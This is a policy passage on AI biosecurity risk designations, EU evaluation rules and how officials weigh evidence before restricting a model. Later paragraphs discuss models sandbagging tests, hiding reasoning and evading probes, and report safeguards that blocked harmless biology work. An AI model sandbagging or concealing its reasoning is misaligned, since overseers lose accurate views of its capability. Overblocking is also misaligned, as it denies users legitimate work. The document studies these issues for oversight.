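The CB-1 decision is a precaution, like OpenAI's "High". In a summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the designation because it is about as capable as models already treated as passing. Anthropic has taken this approach since at least 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it could not rule out uplift, according to *System card*, a summary of the biology tests in that model's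 safety report. The Active Site trial, which included Opus 4, was too small to settle the question of uplift.

For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who tried to get help from Opus 5.5. They found that the model struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the subject did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for scarce human expertise.

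Those weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that Opus 5.5 could replace a specialist on a team. They are weaker evidence that it would not help a team that already had one, because the specialist could reject its bad ideas and correct its errors. In June, Anthropic wrote that it was much less certain about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It put the model below the threshold but judged that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

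Both judgements can be true because of how Anthropic defines CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to the company's policy, explains that the threshold used to refer to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, a change Anthropic calls a clarification. An official who read only that a model was "below CB-2" could easily conclude that the model gives skilled attackers no significant help.

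Anthropic has since released two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with the same designations. It judged Sonnet 5.5 to be below CB-2 because it is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, and it had judged Opus 5.5 partly by comparison with Mythos 5.1. For Haiku 5.5, it ran only automated tests in this area. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, considers such comparisons sensible for a model no more capable than its predecessors. But the designations are not independent, so if the experts underestimated Mythos 5.1, Anthropic may have underestimated the later models too.

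*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also says that, as far as the reviewers know, Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dates from May 2026. A new kind of test would therefore add more to the CB-2 evidence than another comparison would.

### Evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

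Signatories promise to evaluate their models for several serious risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks. The evaluations must have internal validity (their results are sound within the test itself) and external validity (their results are a reasonable guide to what would happen outside it). Other researchers should be able to reproduce them. Signatories must also elicit a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, guard against sandbagging, and bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

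The Code lists question sets, red-teaming, simulations and trials with people as possible methods, and the developer chooses among them. A developer could therefore comply without running an uplift trial if it could defend its other tests. The requirement for external validity is the most relevant to Model M. Its developer would have to explain why a score of 80% on multiple-choice questions is evidence of what people could do with the model.

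### Reading a safety report

An official can check any designation in four steps.

1. Find the exact claim. "Could help a novice" and "could replace a specialist" are very different claims, and "we can't rule it out" is different from "we have shown it".
2. Find out which version the developer tested and who could get access to it, including its tools, safeguards and computing budget.
3. Go through the five steps from a represented fact to real help and find the one with the weakest evidence.
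4. Name the missing test that would do most to strengthen or overturn the claim.

| | Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | Astra, High in biology | Opus 5.5, below CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | It can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems | It might meaningfully help novices | It can't replace scarce experts |
| Access assumed | Special access to cyber capabilities and up to 64 agents | A model that refuses some questions, with refusals counted as correct | The model without the product's extra safeguards |
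| Weakest step | Generalising from two systems to many | Going from written answers to laboratory work | Going from a few experts' experience to every skilled user |
| Missing test | Attacks on more hardened targets, chosen by outsiders | A large trial of novices using Astra | A trial of expert teams on a harmless design problem |

### How much proof to require before acting

Two officials who agree on the probability may still disagree about what to do. Suppose unrestricted release of a usable model would cause 100 units of harm, and restrictions would prevent all of it but cause 5 units of harm themselves. The restrictions are worthwhile if the probability exceeds 5/100, or 5%. The official would then restrict Model M at 10%, 41% or 48%, so none of the three results would change her decision. If the restrictions caused 45 units of harm, she would impose them at 48% but not at 41%, so her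 decision would depend on the result of the small trial.

Some people would act on strong proxy scores because some harms would be irreversible, nobody can ethically run the most relevant test, and conclusive evidence arrives slowly. Active Site ran its trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after newer models had come out. OpenAI's handling of Astra is a good example of early action working. The company began tightening its controls in early August, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

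If a model is wrongly judged to have usable harmful capability, its safeguards will block useful work for no benefit. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, which suggests that many of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work. The intent behind a request can also be unclear. *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* (The Indian Express) describes research that could have served either weapons or medicine, which Anthropic blocked without being certain of its purpose. Precautionary labels also become less informative as more models receive them, and Anthropic now treats even Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, as CB-1.

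Others would wait for demonstrated uplift, because what matters is whether people can do more harm with the model, and neither proxy scores nor expert forecasts predicted the Active Site results well. Requiring a demonstration would also avoid penalizing developers for caution, which can happen when refusals are scored as correct answers.

If that position is wrong, an actual attack may reveal the error before trials do, because trials can miss real benefits to attackers and lag behind new models. By then it would be too late to withdraw a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

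A third group puts more weight on internal evidence, because a model's behaviour can mislead. If a model sandbags, every behavioural test may understate its capability in the same way, and running more of them won't help. Astra's ability to hide its reasoning makes this a practical concern. Internal evidence could also reveal knowledge that unlearning had hidden but not removed.

Probes often respond to topic or wording, so an official who relied on them could restrict almost every model trained on text about pathogens. She could also be falsely reassured, because a probe for sandbagging can miss a model that sandbags without mentioning it. For now, a surprising probe result is better used as a reason for further elicitation, such as retraining the model on harmless material to see whether hidden answers come back.

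For Model M, the estimate of 41% would support an online release with strict biology filters and monitoring, provided the developer could tighten them quickly. It would not support publishing the weights. Before the developer does that, the official should ask for a much larger trial using a version of the model that doesn't refuse.
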